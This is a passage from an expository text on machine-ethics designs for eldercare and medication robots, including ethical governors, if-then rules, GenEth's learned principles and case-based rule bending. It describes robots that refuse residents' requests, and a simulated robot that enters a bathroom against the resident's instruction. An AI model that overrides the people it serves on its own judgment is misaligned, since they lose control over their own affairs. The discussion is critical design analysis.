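So the outcome depends on a guess about why she missed the tablet and on a threshold someone chose for a different purpose. A better model of her habits would improve the guess but would not determine how much an unwanted reminder should count against her health. Dennis and Fisher doubt that simulation can help much with such questions. They argue that it can predict safety risks but is not effective for identifying risks to a person's free will and autonomy. They also think it is unlikely to capture privacy risks when information passes among a family and its health workers.

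Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, calls this robot's ethics "extremely fragile" because a small change to the code could reverse its priorities. For instance, removing the minus sign before the 10 in the formula above would give the highest scores to outcomes closest to the danger.

### The Tufts goal manager

One response to fragile scores is to put some actions beyond their reach. At Tufts University in the mid-2010s, Wilson, in *Robot Assistance in Medication Management Tasks*, described a design that does this inside the goal manager, the component that selects all of the robot's actions. Four things influence its choice:

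- constraints that block forbidden actions;
- social norms that call for a particular action in the current situation;
- actions that the robot learned earlier in a similar situation;
- expected utility, a score for how good the likely results of an action are, adjusted for empathy.

Wilson's example is a distressed woman called Patty who doesn't want to take her medicine. Her robot, SAM, could exploit her attachment to it by crying or threatening to shut down. It could give her the medicine against her will, which Wilson says could amount to battery. It could also reason with her, or listen to her worries and express concern.

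A constraint rules out emotional manipulation, however well it might work. The goal manager might then choose to express concern rather than reason with Patty, because expressing concern has the higher expected utility. Listening may not get her to take this dose on time, but it could build trust that improves later conversations.

The robot calculates an action's utility by simulating the states that would follow and adding up the value of the facts in each. Wilson adjusts these values with two multipliers. An empathy multiplier changes them according to the robot's modelled response to the person's situation. A "means multiplier" gives extra weight to anything the robot uses to reach its goal, so frightening Patty to make her take a tablet would count for more than startling her by accident.

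Wilson reports that a model with these adjustments closely matched people's judgments about trolley problems, in which someone chooses whether one person or five will die. This match is weak evidence about how to treat a worried patient. Wilson described the full architecture as ongoing work and still planned to test it on realistic tasks such as managing medication.

The example also gives SAM no option to accept Patty's refusal or contact a nurse. All four of its options are ways to get her to take the medicine. If a resident has thought about her blood-pressure tablet and decided against it, getting her to take it is the wrong goal, however kindly and patiently the robot pursues it.

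### Comparing the three powers

The table compares the powers in the running example, assuming the resident has agreed to the steps set out earlier. Those steps include an alert to her nurse after three missed days but no messages to her son.

| Power | What the governor does | What it can miss | When it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Stops a message to her son, or another reminder after she has said no | A missed dose to which the controller never responds | The robot should never take the action, whatever the benefit |
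| Rank | Chooses between logging the dose, reminding her and alerting the nurse | A better option that is not on the list | Several actions are acceptable and the best one depends on the circumstances |
| Start | Alerts the nurse after three missed days, even if the controller has planned nothing | A sensor fault that makes a taken dose look missed | Silence could cause harm and people have agreed on the response |

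Of the three powers, ranking is the most likely to look adequate when it isn't, because it always produces a top choice, even from a poor set of actions. The Andersons' robot, for example, ranks six actions, and none of them is to ask the resident whether she meant to skip her tablet. Vanderelst and Winfield's design would let the ethical layer request more candidate actions when none is good enough. Dennis and Fisher reported in 2018 that researchers in Bristol, where the layer was developed, were still working on this.

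Asking a question is often the best action for a governor to start. In Dennis and Fisher's example, a home robot whose owner smokes might check that he knows the risks and, if he does, let him smoke without interfering. Similarly, the governor could have the robot ask the resident once why she hasn't taken her tablet, then allow or block further reminders depending on her answer.

The governor of a care robot will usually need to block, rank and start actions. It should block forbidden actions before it ranks the rest, so that a high score for health can't justify threatening the patient or withholding a glass of water. It should also check the actions it starts itself, because an alert to the wrong relative breaks the agreement with the patient whichever component proposed it. For insulin, the governor also needs its own timer. If it relies on the controller to report a missed dose, a fault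 in the controller can stop both from responding.

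## Writing obligations and prohibitions as if-then rules

If a governor can start actions, its designers must specify exactly when it should do so. They can use an if-then rule, which pairs a response with a condition that the software can check. Shim and Arkin, in *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, set out six such rules for a robot that mediates between a person with Parkinson's disease and their carer. The robot sits in on their sessions, such as the weekly sorting of medicines.

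### Why a blank face threatens dignity

Parkinson's disease reduces people's control over their muscles, including facial muscles. Many patients develop facial masking, a blank expression that no longer shows what they feel. A woman who is ashamed of spilling her tablets may look indifferent, and her carer may treat her as if she were. *Assistive robots for the social management of health* (Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz, 2020) notes that others often see people with Parkinson's as less extraverted and more neurotic than they are.

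Shim's project page, *Intervening Ethical Governor*, attributes the loss of dignity to a mismatch in which the patient feels shame or embarrassment and the carer doesn't respond with enough empathy. The robot's "ethical adaptor" estimates the patient's shame and the carer's empathy, and makes the robot gesture when the gap between them is too wide. The governor handles more extreme situations, in which somebody breaks a rule of acceptable conduct, and can make the robot speak as well as gesture.

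### From a raised voice to a response

Each rule has seven fields. This is the rule against yelling, with the descriptions shortened:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Three clinical sources |
| Activity | Active |
| Brief description | The patient is yelling |
| Full description | Yelling signals anger, which the carer or the robot needs to control |
| Logical form | PatientVoiceOverThreshold AND YellingOverTimeThreshold |
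| Response output | g1 |

To apply this rule, the robot first measures the average loudness of the patient's voice, α, over the opening minutes of the session. The first half of the condition is true when her voice rises above α + τ<sub>voiceDB</sub>, where τ<sub>voiceDB</sub> is a fixed margin in decibels. The second half is true when it stays above that level for longer than a set time, τ<sub>yellingTime</sub>. Shim and Arkin planned to find both thresholds by experiment and give no values. If the average were 60 decibels, the margin 15 and the time five seconds, a six-second shout at 80 decibels would trigger the rule, but a two-second one would not.

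Software called the evidence generator turns the microphone data into these true-or-false statements and stores them in a shared memory. The rule interpreter compares the statements with the logical form of every active rule. When both parts of the yelling condition are true, the interpreter issues the response output g1, which points to a set of phrases and gestures for angry patients. The action generator picks one of each at random, so the robot might turn its head to the patient and say, "Let's calm down now."

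If several rules fire at once, the governor ranks them by priorities that an expert has set and chooses at random between equals. The robot speaks only the phrase from the top-ranked rule, but it can add gestures from the others if they don't use the same motors. The governor also keeps a short history and stops using an intervention that has just failed. A medication reminder could use the same filter to avoid repeating a prompt that the resident has ignored.

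Comparing a patient's voice volume with her own average allows for people who naturally speak loudly. But a patient who arrives angry would raise that average, and the robot could then miss the yelling that follows.

### The six rules

| Rule | Type | When it fires | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelling | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays too loud for too long | Tell her to calm down |
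| Foul language | Prohibition | The patient uses more offensive words than a set limit | Tell her to calm down |
| Interrupting | Prohibition | The patient talks over the carer, except to say "uh-huh" or similar | Tell her to calm down |
| Withdrawn silence | Prohibition | The patient's voice stays below a threshold for too long | Ask if she feels bad, or tell a joke |
| Staying in the session | Obligation | The seat sensor doesn't detect the patient for too long | Ask her to come back |
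| Safety | Obligation | The situation matches a recorded risk to the patient or carer | Warn them both and ask them to stop |

Most of these obligations and prohibitions bind the patient, whereas those discussed earlier bound the robot. Every logical form describes a violation, and the interpreter responds in the same way whether the patient has done something forbidden or failed to do something required.

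Rules lose some of their meaning when they are written as conditions. The full description of the interrupting rule concerns a patient who interrupts "excessively", but its logical form contains no count, so one interruption is enough to trigger it. The rule on silence has a more serious problem. Parkinson's often softens the voice as well as reducing facial expression, so a microphone may register silence when the patient is speaking quietly. The robot would then mistake a symptom for reluctance to take part, which is the kind of misunderstanding it is meant to prevent.

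An expert in occupational therapy for Parkinson's disease reviewed the rules before Shim and Arkin published them. The expert asked Shim and Arkin to put safety above everything else, make more use of the patient's diagnosis and history, and change the robot's responses so that they did not blame patients. They revised the rules and responses accordingly.

### What older people thought of the robot

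In 2017, Shim, Arkin and Michael Pettinati reported putting the governor on Nao, a small humanoid robot. Winfield, Michael and colleagues explain in *Machine Ethics* that the robot could sense how loudly the patient spoke, when the patient stood up to leave, and when another person asked the patient to take a medicine. The researchers made four videos in which people acted out yelling, silence, an attempt to leave and a safety risk. In the safety video, the robot warned that the patient had reacted badly to the medicine before.

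They showed the videos to nine people aged 60 or over and interviewed each with the same open-ended questions. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz report that participants found the safety intervention the most appropriate and essential of the four. Participants reacted badly to the other three, in which the robot sounded judgmental, commanding and critical of the patient. They would have preferred the robot to subtly signal to the carer and let the carer put things right.

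The reaction is less surprising because one source for the three rules about anger is a 2006 guide to outpatient treatment for substance abuse. The guide advises staff to identify inappropriate behaviour, say that it is not allowed, and explain the consequences if it continues. Shim and Arkin softened this into phrases such as "Let's calm down now", but the robot still tells an adult, in front of somebody else, how to behave.

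The safety warning may have done better because it gave people information they needed, while the other interventions criticised the patient. Another possible reason is that it may have been the only one addressed to the carer. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz write that the robot always spoke to the patient, but the warning that Winfield and colleagues quote calls the patient "he", as if the robot were talking to the carer. A study of nine people watching acted scenes can't show which explanation is right, or how someone with Parkinson's would feel if a robot corrected them in person. Winfield and colleagues class this robot and four other early ethical robots as proofs of concept, far from practical use.

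### Whose conduct the rules cover

Five of the six rules apply only to what the patient does. The safety rule mentions the carer, but only as someone who might be at risk. If the carer shouts at the patient and she shouts back, the robot tells her to calm down, but the carer's shouting triggers no rule unless somebody has recorded shouting as a risk.

Shim and Arkin wanted to protect the dignity of both patient and carer. They chose these six rules to cover a broad range of cases that a robot could detect, and expected to add more. The imbalance more likely comes from the clinical guides, which tell professionals how to manage patients, than from limits on detection, because the robot already has a microphone for the carer and could apply the yelling rule to both people. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz list problems that a mediator should look for on the carer's side, such as rushing the patient,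 blaming them or depriving them of agency, and some of these would be much harder to detect than a loud voice.

In partial defence of the design, the ethical adaptor also responds to a carer who shows too little empathy. But it uses gestures, while the governor corrects the patient aloud. The more public correction therefore goes to the patient, who has already lost some control over how others see her.

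The rules may also take away some of the patient's remaining ways to express herself. A patient whose face no longer shows displeasure can still raise her voice, fall silent or walk out. A robot that intervenes each time treats these acts as misconduct, when they may be her clearest way of telling the carer that something is wrong. The obligation to stay is the hardest to defend, because an adult with decision-making capacity can leave a therapy session whenever she likes.

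Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe a study in which family carers of people with dementia wanted a robot to act as a neutral third party and get the person to do things they resisted, such as taking medicine. But a robot isn't neutral if its rules apply almost entirely to one of the two people, and the patient is likely to notice.

The subtle signal that participants suggested would spare the patient a public correction. But if she doesn't know what the signal means, the robot is secretly reporting on her. The signal also helps little when the carer is causing the trouble.

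### A robot that refuses to fetch something

Shim and Arkin's rules respond to what sensors can measure. A robot that fetches objects also has to decide whether to obey a request, which can depend on why the person made it. Competitions at robotics conferences have set teams this problem. The first, in 2021, received one entry, and Open Roboethics Institute's *Second Roboethics Competition* (2022) reports five the following year. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* describes the 2021 entry, JEEVES, as cautious about delivering hazardous items to minors and animals.

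*ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) proposes a care-home robot that sometimes refuses commands. The idea of intelligent disobedience comes from guide dogs, which learn to disobey a command that would endanger their handler. The entry, written for a challenge at ICRA, a large international robotics conference, describes a five-step process and doesn't include a list of coded rules.

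Their example is Mohammed, a resident with breathing problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks the robot to help him relax by bringing a bag from another room. The robot's standing objective is to protect his health, and its immediate objective is to help him relax. It must then recognise how he plans to relax. It offers him chewing gum already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it infers that he wants a cigarette.

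Next, the robot checks whether the plan fits its standing objective. Smoking could make his breathing worse, but a refusal could worsen his depression, so the way the robot refuses matters. In the last step, mediation, it declines and suggests that he meditate, chew gum or talk to a nurse. A visitor who asked for the same bag might hear only that smoking is not allowed.

The central part of this process could be written as one if-then rule: if the person's plan conflicts with a strict objective, don't carry it out, and look for an alternative. The difficulty is establishing whether the condition is met. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that the bag might contain a phone that Mohammed wants for entertainment, and that they assume he shares the robot's concern for his health, when he might choose to smoke if the decision were his. Bringing him his own bag is also not the same as letting him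 smoke indoors, since the robot could bring it and remind him of the home's rule.

The entry mentions medicine only in a list of items that could raise an ethical conflict, along with wallets and medical records. Medicine needs more attention, because a rule that treats all of it as a sensitive item would apply equally to safe and dangerous requests. A resident who asks for her own tablet at the right time should get it. If she asks again an hour later, she may be about to take a second dose. If she asks for her neighbour's tablets, the robot should refuse.

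Paster and colleagues did not build the robot. They suggest testing the idea in a simulation, and in a video game where one player acts as the resident and another as the robot, but they report no results. They also note that designers must still decide when the robot should disobey, so the framework helps organise that decision but does not provide the values to base it on.

### Three rules for the blood-pressure tablet

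The rules below use the same if-then format for the case of the resident who acknowledges a reminder but doesn't take her tablet. They follow the steps she agreed with her prescriber. The 30 minutes is an invented figure.

| Rule | Type | If | Then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask her | Obligation | ReminderAcknowledged AND NoIntakeDetectedFor30Minutes AND NotYetAskedToday | Ask whether she has taken the tablet or means to skip it |
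| 2. Accept a refusal | Prohibition | RefusedTodaysDose | Block further reminders for this dose, ask once for her reason, and offer a call to the pharmacist |
| 3. Tell the nurse | Obligation | MissedOrUncertainDaysInARow ≥ 3 | Tell her that it is alerting the nurse, then do so |

All three rules bind the robot and require nothing of the resident. Each rule's origin field would list her agreement.

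Suppose she acknowledges the reminder at ten past eight on Monday. At twenty to nine the sensors still show no sign that she has taken the tablet, so Rule 1 applies and the robot asks her about it. She says, "Not today." Under Rule 2, the robot then stops the reminders and offers her the call, which she declines. If the same thing happens on Tuesday and Wednesday, the robot alerts the nurse under Rule 3.

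*Ethics 4.0*, a study of how people judge a nurse or robot whose patient refuses medication, offers some support for Rule 2. Participants found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, and saw the nurse or robot that did so as warmer. But they saw a nurse or robot that put the patient's health first as more competent and trustworthy, so a robot that follows Rule 2 may seem less capable to the resident's family.

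The wording of the alert in Rule 3 matters too. Chita-Tegmark and Scheutz describe an experiment in which a robot summarised a patient's progress for a health worker. People who read the exchange thought the patient was more competent, honest and self-disciplined when the robot talked about her choices and difficulties than when it talked about her compliance. The nurse should therefore read that the resident has chosen to skip three tablets, along with her reason if she gave one, rather than that she "failed to comply", which could lead the nurse to think less of her.

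Suppose that at two o'clock on Monday the resident changes her mind and asks the robot to bring her the tablet. Rule 1 doesn't apply, because the robot has already asked her that day. Rule 2 blocks reminders, but she is making a request. Rule 3 can't apply for another two days. None of the rules covers whether the robot should fetch the tablet.

If the robot refuses, it keeps her from a medicine that her doctor prescribed and she now wants. If it agrees, she might take a second dose, because she could have taken the first at noon without the sensors noticing. A fourth rule could let the robot fetch the tablet until a time set by the pharmacist, if the day's compartment in the dispenser is still full. She might still ask too late, or the compartment might be empty because she left the tablet on the kitchen table. Each new rule can also conflict with an earlier one, so designers need to check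 the whole set before anyone relies on it.

They also need to decide what the robot does when no rule applies. Shim and Arkin's governor lets the session continue, which is reasonable when a carer is beside the patient, but the resident with the blood-pressure tablet lives alone. If she asks an unforeseen question about her medicine, the robot should tell her that it can't judge whether the tablet is safe to take now, and offer to call the pharmacist.

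## Deriving a principle from ethicists' judgments

People who write if-then rules by hand have to foresee every case, and they can easily miss one, as with the resident who changed her mind at two o'clock. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson instead collected ethicists' verdicts on particular cases and had software find a principle that fits them. Misselhorn criticised the result in 2019, but called it the most detailed and promising attempt to give a geriatric care system moral capacities.

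The Andersons start from Ross's prima facie duties. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty should take priority in a conflict, which doesn't help a machine. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, the Andersons add that people's intuitions differ and that people tend to favour whichever duty serves their own interests. They therefore adopted John Rawls's method of generalising from intuitions about particular cases, testing the result on further cases, and revising it until it agrees with intuition.

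### From a doctor's adviser to a reminder robot

MedEthEx, the Andersons' program from 2006, advised health workers on the original form of the medication dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment. It scored the two options, accepting the refusal and trying again to persuade the patient, on three duties: respecting autonomy, preventing harm and doing good. A score of −2 meant a strong violation, 2 meant strong satisfaction, and 0 meant the duty wasn't involved.

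In one of Anderson and Anderson's examples, a man refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. He understands the consequences, and the complications the drug would prevent are unlikely to be severe. Accepting his refusal scores 2 for autonomy, −1 for preventing harm and −1 for doing good. Trying again to change his mind scores −1, 1 and 1. Anderson and Anderson write that medical ethicists would say the doctor should accept his decision.

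The dilemma has 18 possible combinations of scores. The Andersons gave the software the right answers for four of them, drawing on Buchanan and Brock's discussion of similar cases. The software then found a principle that also gave the right answers for the other 14. Under this principle, a doctor should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit.

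In *ETHEL*, Anderson and Anderson (2008) applied the idea to eldercare. Their EthEl system decides when to remind a patient and when a refusal is serious enough to report to an overseer. Notifying the overseer replaces the doctor's second attempt at persuasion.

By 2010 the Andersons had programmed a principle of this kind into Nao, the small humanoid robot that Shim and Arkin later used. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they explain that the overseer, typically a doctor, enters five things: when the dose is due, the most harm that missing it could do, how long that harm would take to occur, the most good the dose could do, and how long before that good is lost. The robot uses these figures to calculate its duty scores, which it updates as time passes. It reminds the patient once reminding becomes preferable to waiting, and emails the overseer only when the patient could be harmed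 or could lose considerable benefit.

The timings suit the running example well. If the doctor enters that missed blood-pressure tablets take several days to cause harm, the robot doesn't need to email anyone on the first morning.

However, the robot's principle, as Scientific American gives it, omits MedEthEx's condition that a refusal should be challenged only if it is less than fully autonomous. The robot challenges any refusal that would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. Its principle assumes that the patient is a competent adult. A doctor who followed MedEthEx would therefore accept the refusal of the man with religious objections, but the robot would report it.

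The change has a reasonable defence, since the robot can't judge how autonomous a refusal is and its email leaves a human free to accept the man's decision. But the email also discloses something he may have wanted to keep private, and a competent adult with a settled objection has the strongest claim to be left alone.

### How GenEth finds a principle

MedEthEx began with three duties that the Andersons had chosen, but GenEth, which they presented in 2013, begins with none. An ethicist describes a dilemma with two possible actions and enters example cases, and the software prompts the ethicist to identify which features make one action better than the other.

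GenEth represents an action as a list of duty scores, and a case as the difference between two such lists. *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents* gives the example of a patient who has refused a dose and will come to harm if he misses it. Each action is scored first for preventing harm and then for autonomy. Notifying the overseer scores (1, −1), and not notifying scores (−1, 1). The ethicist prefers notifying, so the software subtracts the scores for not notifying from those for notifying and stores the case as (2, −2), which means that notifying is two steps better at preventing harm and two steps worse for autonomy.

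The software also stores the reverse, (−2, 2), as an example of a wrong choice. It then searches for a principle made of clauses, each setting minimum differences. At first the minimums are so low that every case passes, including the wrong choices. The software raises them a step at a time until the wrong choices fail. If a right choice also fails, the software adds another clause that this choice passes. It stops when all the right choices pass and none of the wrong ones do.

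This technique, inductive logic programming, derives logical rules from examples. Anderson and Anderson chose it because it works with few examples and produces a rule that people can read. They also report an earlier proof that giving each duty a fixed weight and adding up the results can't capture how duties interact.

For medication reminders, Anderson and Anderson entered four cases, each of which forced GenEth to add something:

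| What the patient does | What is at stake | Verdict | What GenEth added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the dose | Harm if she misses it | Notify | A duty to minimise harm, scored from −1 to 1 |
| Refuses the dose | A small benefit, such as more comfort | Do not notify | Duties to maximise benefit and respect for autonomy |
| Refuses the dose | A considerable benefit, such as the end of debilitating symptoms | Notify | A wider scale for benefit, from −2 to 2 |
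| Doesn't respond at all | A small benefit | Notify | A duty to maximise interaction |

The considerable-benefit case shows how the software handles a contradiction. On the original scale, it had the same scores as the small-benefit case, yet the ethicist gave the opposite verdict. GenEth flagged the contradiction and prompted the ethicist to either change a verdict or find a difference between the cases. The ethicist decided that the benefits differed in size, so the scale had to be extended.

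The three refusals produce the following principle. Each difference is the score for notifying minus the score for not notifying, and a positive harm difference means that notifying prevents harm better. The robot should notify the overseer if any of these clauses holds:

- **Harm clause:** the harm difference is at least 1.
- **Benefit clause:** the benefit difference is at least 3.
- **Autonomy clause:** the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3, and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

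### Applying the medication principle

For the patient who will come to harm, the harm difference is 2, so the harm clause holds and the robot notifies the overseer.

Suppose instead that a patient refuses a medicine that would make her a little more comfortable. Notifying scores 1 for benefit and −1 for autonomy, and not notifying scores the opposite. The differences are 0 for harm, 2 for benefit and −2 for autonomy. The harm clause fails because 0 is less than 1, the benefit clause because 2 is less than 3, and the autonomy clause because −2 is less than −1. The robot therefore doesn't notify anyone.

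Notifying against a patient's wishes always fails the autonomy clause. The clause matters when the software compares the actions in the opposite order, testing whether not notifying is preferable to notifying. Not notifying then has differences of 0, −2 and 2, which satisfy the clause, so it is the preferable action.

The harm clause sets no minimum for autonomy. If notifying is even one step better at preventing harm, the robot notifies, however much the patient objects. If the autonomy scale ran to −10 instead of −1, the robot would still notify even at a difference of −20. The harm scale is also so short that a bad headache and a fatal loss of blood sugar both score −1, if they count as harm at all. Draper and Sorell's participants broadly reserved exceptions to autonomy for serious harm, which this scale doesn't distinguish from other harm.

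The robot's response therefore depends on how someone enters the resident's blood-pressure tablet, and doctors who agree about the medical facts could enter it differently. One doctor could reasonably say that the tablet prevents harm, because untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke. If the doctor enters a missed dose as a harm of one degree, the harm clause holds and the robot alerts the nurse. Another doctor might say that one tablet gives the resident a small benefit, in which case the robot accepts her refusal. If the doctor instead calls the benefit considerable, the benefit difference is 4 and the robot alerts the nurse.

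The case of the non-responding patient adds a clause to notify the overseer if the interaction difference is at least 1. Anderson and Anderson reason that the overseer should know that a patient isn't responding. This makes sense in a care facility, where a nurse can look in within minutes. For a resident who lives alone, it could mean an alert each time she dozes through a reminder for a mild painkiller. In the illustrative table for the three medicines, the robot instead reminds her once more and then logs the dose.

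### Sorting six actions

The medication principle is used to choose between two actions, whereas the robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) chooses among several. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) defines a value-driven agent as one that decides its next action using a principle drawn from cases by inductive logic programming.

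The robot's table, shown earlier, gives each of six actions a row of scores on seven duties. The robot sorts these rows much as a computer sorts names, by comparing two at a time. For each pair it subtracts one row from the other and checks whether the principle prefers the first action. In that example, "remind" comes out on top. Subtracting each of the other rows from the row for "remind" gives these differences, leaving out the three duties that score zero throughout:

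| Comparison | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remind minus charge | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind minus engage | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remind minus warn | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remind minus notify | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Remind minus seek task | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

"Remind" easily beats "engage" because it is better on one duty and no worse on the others. Every other comparison involves a trade-off. "Remind" beats "seek task" only if the principle ranks keeping a commitment above an equally large loss in the patient's good, and it beats "charge" only if the commitment outweighs the robot's readiness. These are moral judgments that an ethicist may well share, but sorting the actions only applies them.

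The scores change during the day while the principle stays the same. Anderson and Anderson illustrate this with an imagined EthEl robot in an assisted-living facility. It reminds a resident to take a medicine for his comfort. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he'll take it later, so the robot accepts the delay and carries on with its rounds. Later, the medicine becomes more urgent, because a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in a lot of pain without it. The robot reminds him again and he ignores it. It explains why it can't accept another delay, which gives him a chance to respond, and tells a nurse when he still doesn't answer.

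### The Ethical Turing Test

The Andersons checked GenEth's principles with an Ethical Turing Test, adapted from Alan Turing's proposal for judging machine intelligence. A machine passes if a significant number of its answers to ethical dilemmas match those of an ethicist. The Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, whether to reconsider a refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving.

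Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) matched the system's. One ethicist agreed with the system on every question, two disagreed on three questions each, one disagreed on four, and one disagreed on seven. All five agreed with the system on 17 questions, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11.

The ethicist with the perfect record was the one who worked on the project. Without that person's answers, the rate falls to 95 out of 112, or about 85%, which is still high. But about 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. Its principle has to reproduce the verdicts on those cases, so those questions test whether other ethicists share those verdicts. Only the remaining 40% test whether the principle extends to new cases.

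The ethicists disagreed most about whether to ask a patient to reconsider a refused treatment. This was the original MedEthEx dilemma, on which the Andersons had claimed that bioethicists agreed. The Andersons reply that the topic is ethically sensitive and that an autonomous system is less likely to work on it. The ethicists agreed more about medication reminders, which is encouraging for the use of a reminder robot, although EthEl's reminder dilemma was adapted from the treatment one.

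Anderson and Anderson expected to improve the result by rewording the questions to make the ethical features clearer. This might remove real misunderstandings, but it could also raise the score without improving the principle, because much of ethical judgment consists of recognizing features such as harm and autonomy, which the reworded questions would name. In a resident's home, nobody labels these features for the robot. It has to infer from a button press and a sensor reading that the resident has refused, and the test didn't cover that step.

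Wright (2022), in *A Lesson From AI*, summarises a paper which argues that ethics is not an imitation game and warns against treating it as neatly packaged. The criticism applies more to the test than to the principle. A machine could match ethicists' answers without a sound basis, but the Andersons' robot can show which clause of its principle led to an action and which cases produced that clause. A nurse who thinks an alert was wrong can then dispute the ethicists' original verdict.

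### Whose judgments and whose scores

Ethicists score the training cases, and the overseer enters the harm and benefit of each medicine. The resident supplies none of the five figures that the Nao prototype needs, and none of those figures measures how much she would mind an alert. The robot would treat two residents with the same prescription the same way, even if one wanted her daughter to know everything and the other wanted to be left alone.

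Misselhorn thinks this follows from the decision to rely on experts. She questions what makes somebody an expert in ethics and would start from older people's own values instead. She admits that simply recording their preferences is risky, because some older people come to believe they don't deserve treatment. She would talk such answers through with them.

Ethicists can also have a more limited role. Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) reviewed research on robots in healthcare, education and private homes, then had two focus groups of technology ethics experts validate a list of the main topics and values. Experts in this role can point out that a governor does not account for privacy, and let the resident decide how much her privacy matters.

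The Andersons have several replies to the worry that ethicists disagree. In their 2009 article, they argue that disputes such as abortion attract attention and hide how much people agree on, including that slavery is wrong. They think that scoring a contested case may resolve it, or will at least show whether the parties disagree about which features are present, how strongly those features are present, or how much each one matters. They also say that machines probably shouldn't act where ethicists reach no consensus. Anderson and colleagues add that people are more likely to agree about how machines should treat us than about how we should treat one another.

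The suggestion about scoring is the most convincing of these. The three doctors who entered the blood-pressure tablet differently would quickly see that they disagreed about whether to call a missed dose a harm or a lost benefit. The proposal to keep machines out of contested decisions is harder to apply to a reminder robot. Draper and Sorell, both ethicists, changed their own position on missed-tablet alerts between two publications in 2014. If that counts as a lack of consensus, then under this proposal the robot shouldn't decide whether to tell the nurse. But not telling the nurse is also a decision, so the robot still needs a default, such as following the steps the resident agreed to in advance.

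### Cases outside the training set

Anderson and Anderson call the principle's answers to new cases "provisional". GenEth makes each clause no stricter than the training cases require, so the principle can cover situations outside those cases, but its answers to some of them may be wrong.

In every training case, notifying and not notifying had opposite scores on each duty. The medication principle can produce contradictory results when they don't. Suppose a designer gives not notifying a harm score of 0 instead of −1, because the sensors may have missed the resident taking her tablet. Notifying scores 1 on harm, both actions score 0 on benefit, and the autonomy scores are the usual −1 for notifying and 1 for not notifying. The harm difference is now 1, so notifying is preferable under the harm clause. With the actions reversed, the harm difference is −1 and the autonomy difference is 2,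 so not notifying is preferable under the autonomy clause. Each action therefore counts as better than the other. The Andersons let their robot choose freely between equally preferable actions, so whether the nurse gets an alert could depend on a detail such as the order in which the software lists them.

An ethicist could correct this by entering the case with a verdict, and GenEth would tighten the clauses. Anderson and Anderson also planned to cover actions whose scores don't mirror each other. But as Scientific American explains, the learning happens while people design the software, and the robot then applies the finished principle. A resident affected by a gap in the principle has to wait until somebody notices it, asks an ethicist and updates the robot. The next approach keeps the individual cases available after installation, so the robot can consult them when a rule gives a doubtful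 answer.

Some mistakes come from missing facts rather than the principle. If nobody has told the robot that the resident's doctor stopped her tablets, it may wrongly alert the nurse when she doesn't take one. The robot can still cite the clause that led to the alert and trace that clause to a case on which ethicists agreed, so the nurse may find the explanation persuasive even though the resident was right.

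## Letting recorded cases override the rules

A robot that uses case-based reasoning handles a new situation by retrieving the most similar recorded cases and taking its answer from the verdicts people gave on them. Ramanayake and Nallur use this method to decide when a medication robot may break one of its rules.

They call this pro-social rule bending, adapting a term from management research for knowingly breaking a rule to benefit someone. To study how people do it, *Immune Moral Models?* (Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur, 2021) asked participants how to hand out COVID-19 vaccines. The rule reserved the vaccines for a high-risk group, but giving a few doses to social influencers might have done more good overall. Participants' willingness to break the rule was related to what those affected stood to gain or lose, and neither strict rule-following nor adding up the benefits fully explained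 this relationship.

*Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment* (2023) describes the first robot built on this idea, which existed only in simulation. The robot follows a resident around her home to record her daily activities, but she tells it not to follow her into the bathroom. She usually stays there for about 10 minutes, with a standard deviation of 5. In one run she never comes out. A robot that strictly follows its rules stays outside, and one that adds up utility scores goes in only after a long wait. The rule-bending robot goes in after about 15 minutes. In another run she is just slow, taking 20 minutes, and the rule-bending robot walks in on her for no benefit. The other two robots do better in that run. The designers had weighted wellbeing at 9 out of 10 and autonomy at 3 for the rule-bending robot, so it was likely to err by intruding.

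### Finding the nearest cases

The medication robot has the two rules described earlier: obey the resident, and report to the care worker if the resident acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine. Logging the missed dose instead of reporting it breaks the second rule, so the robot needs a reason to make an exception.

Those grounds come from one care practitioner with more than ten years' experience in care facilities, who judged every case in the robot's case base. Each case records what the robot perceived, the calculated autonomy and wellbeing scores, the proposed action, the practitioner's verdict, and the value behind it.

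For a new situation, the robot takes a weighted vote among the three closest cases, a method called K-nearest neighbours with K = 3. A case's weight is 1 divided by its distance from the new situation, so closer cases count for more, but any case within 0.1 gets a weight of 10. Suppose the practitioner approved of logging in a case at a distance of 0.05 and disapproved of it in two others at 0.2 and 0.25. The first case has a weight of 10 and the others have weights of 5 and 4, a total of 9, so the robot treats logging as acceptable.

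The governor's log includes these cases and their distances. One person judged every case, so the three votes reflect one person's opinion, although the robot's stock explanation attributes the verdict to "experts". The search also returns three cases even when none of them matches well. If the resident's doctor stopped her tablets yesterday and no case covers that, the robot will treat her like anybody else who missed a dose. And because the calculated scores are part of each case, a badly chosen score can lead the robot to the wrong cases.

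### The order of checks

For each possible action, the governor first gets the practitioner's opinion from the case base and then looks at whether the action breaks a rule. There are four combinations:

| Practitioner's cases | Does the action break a rule? | What the governor does |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | No | Allows it |
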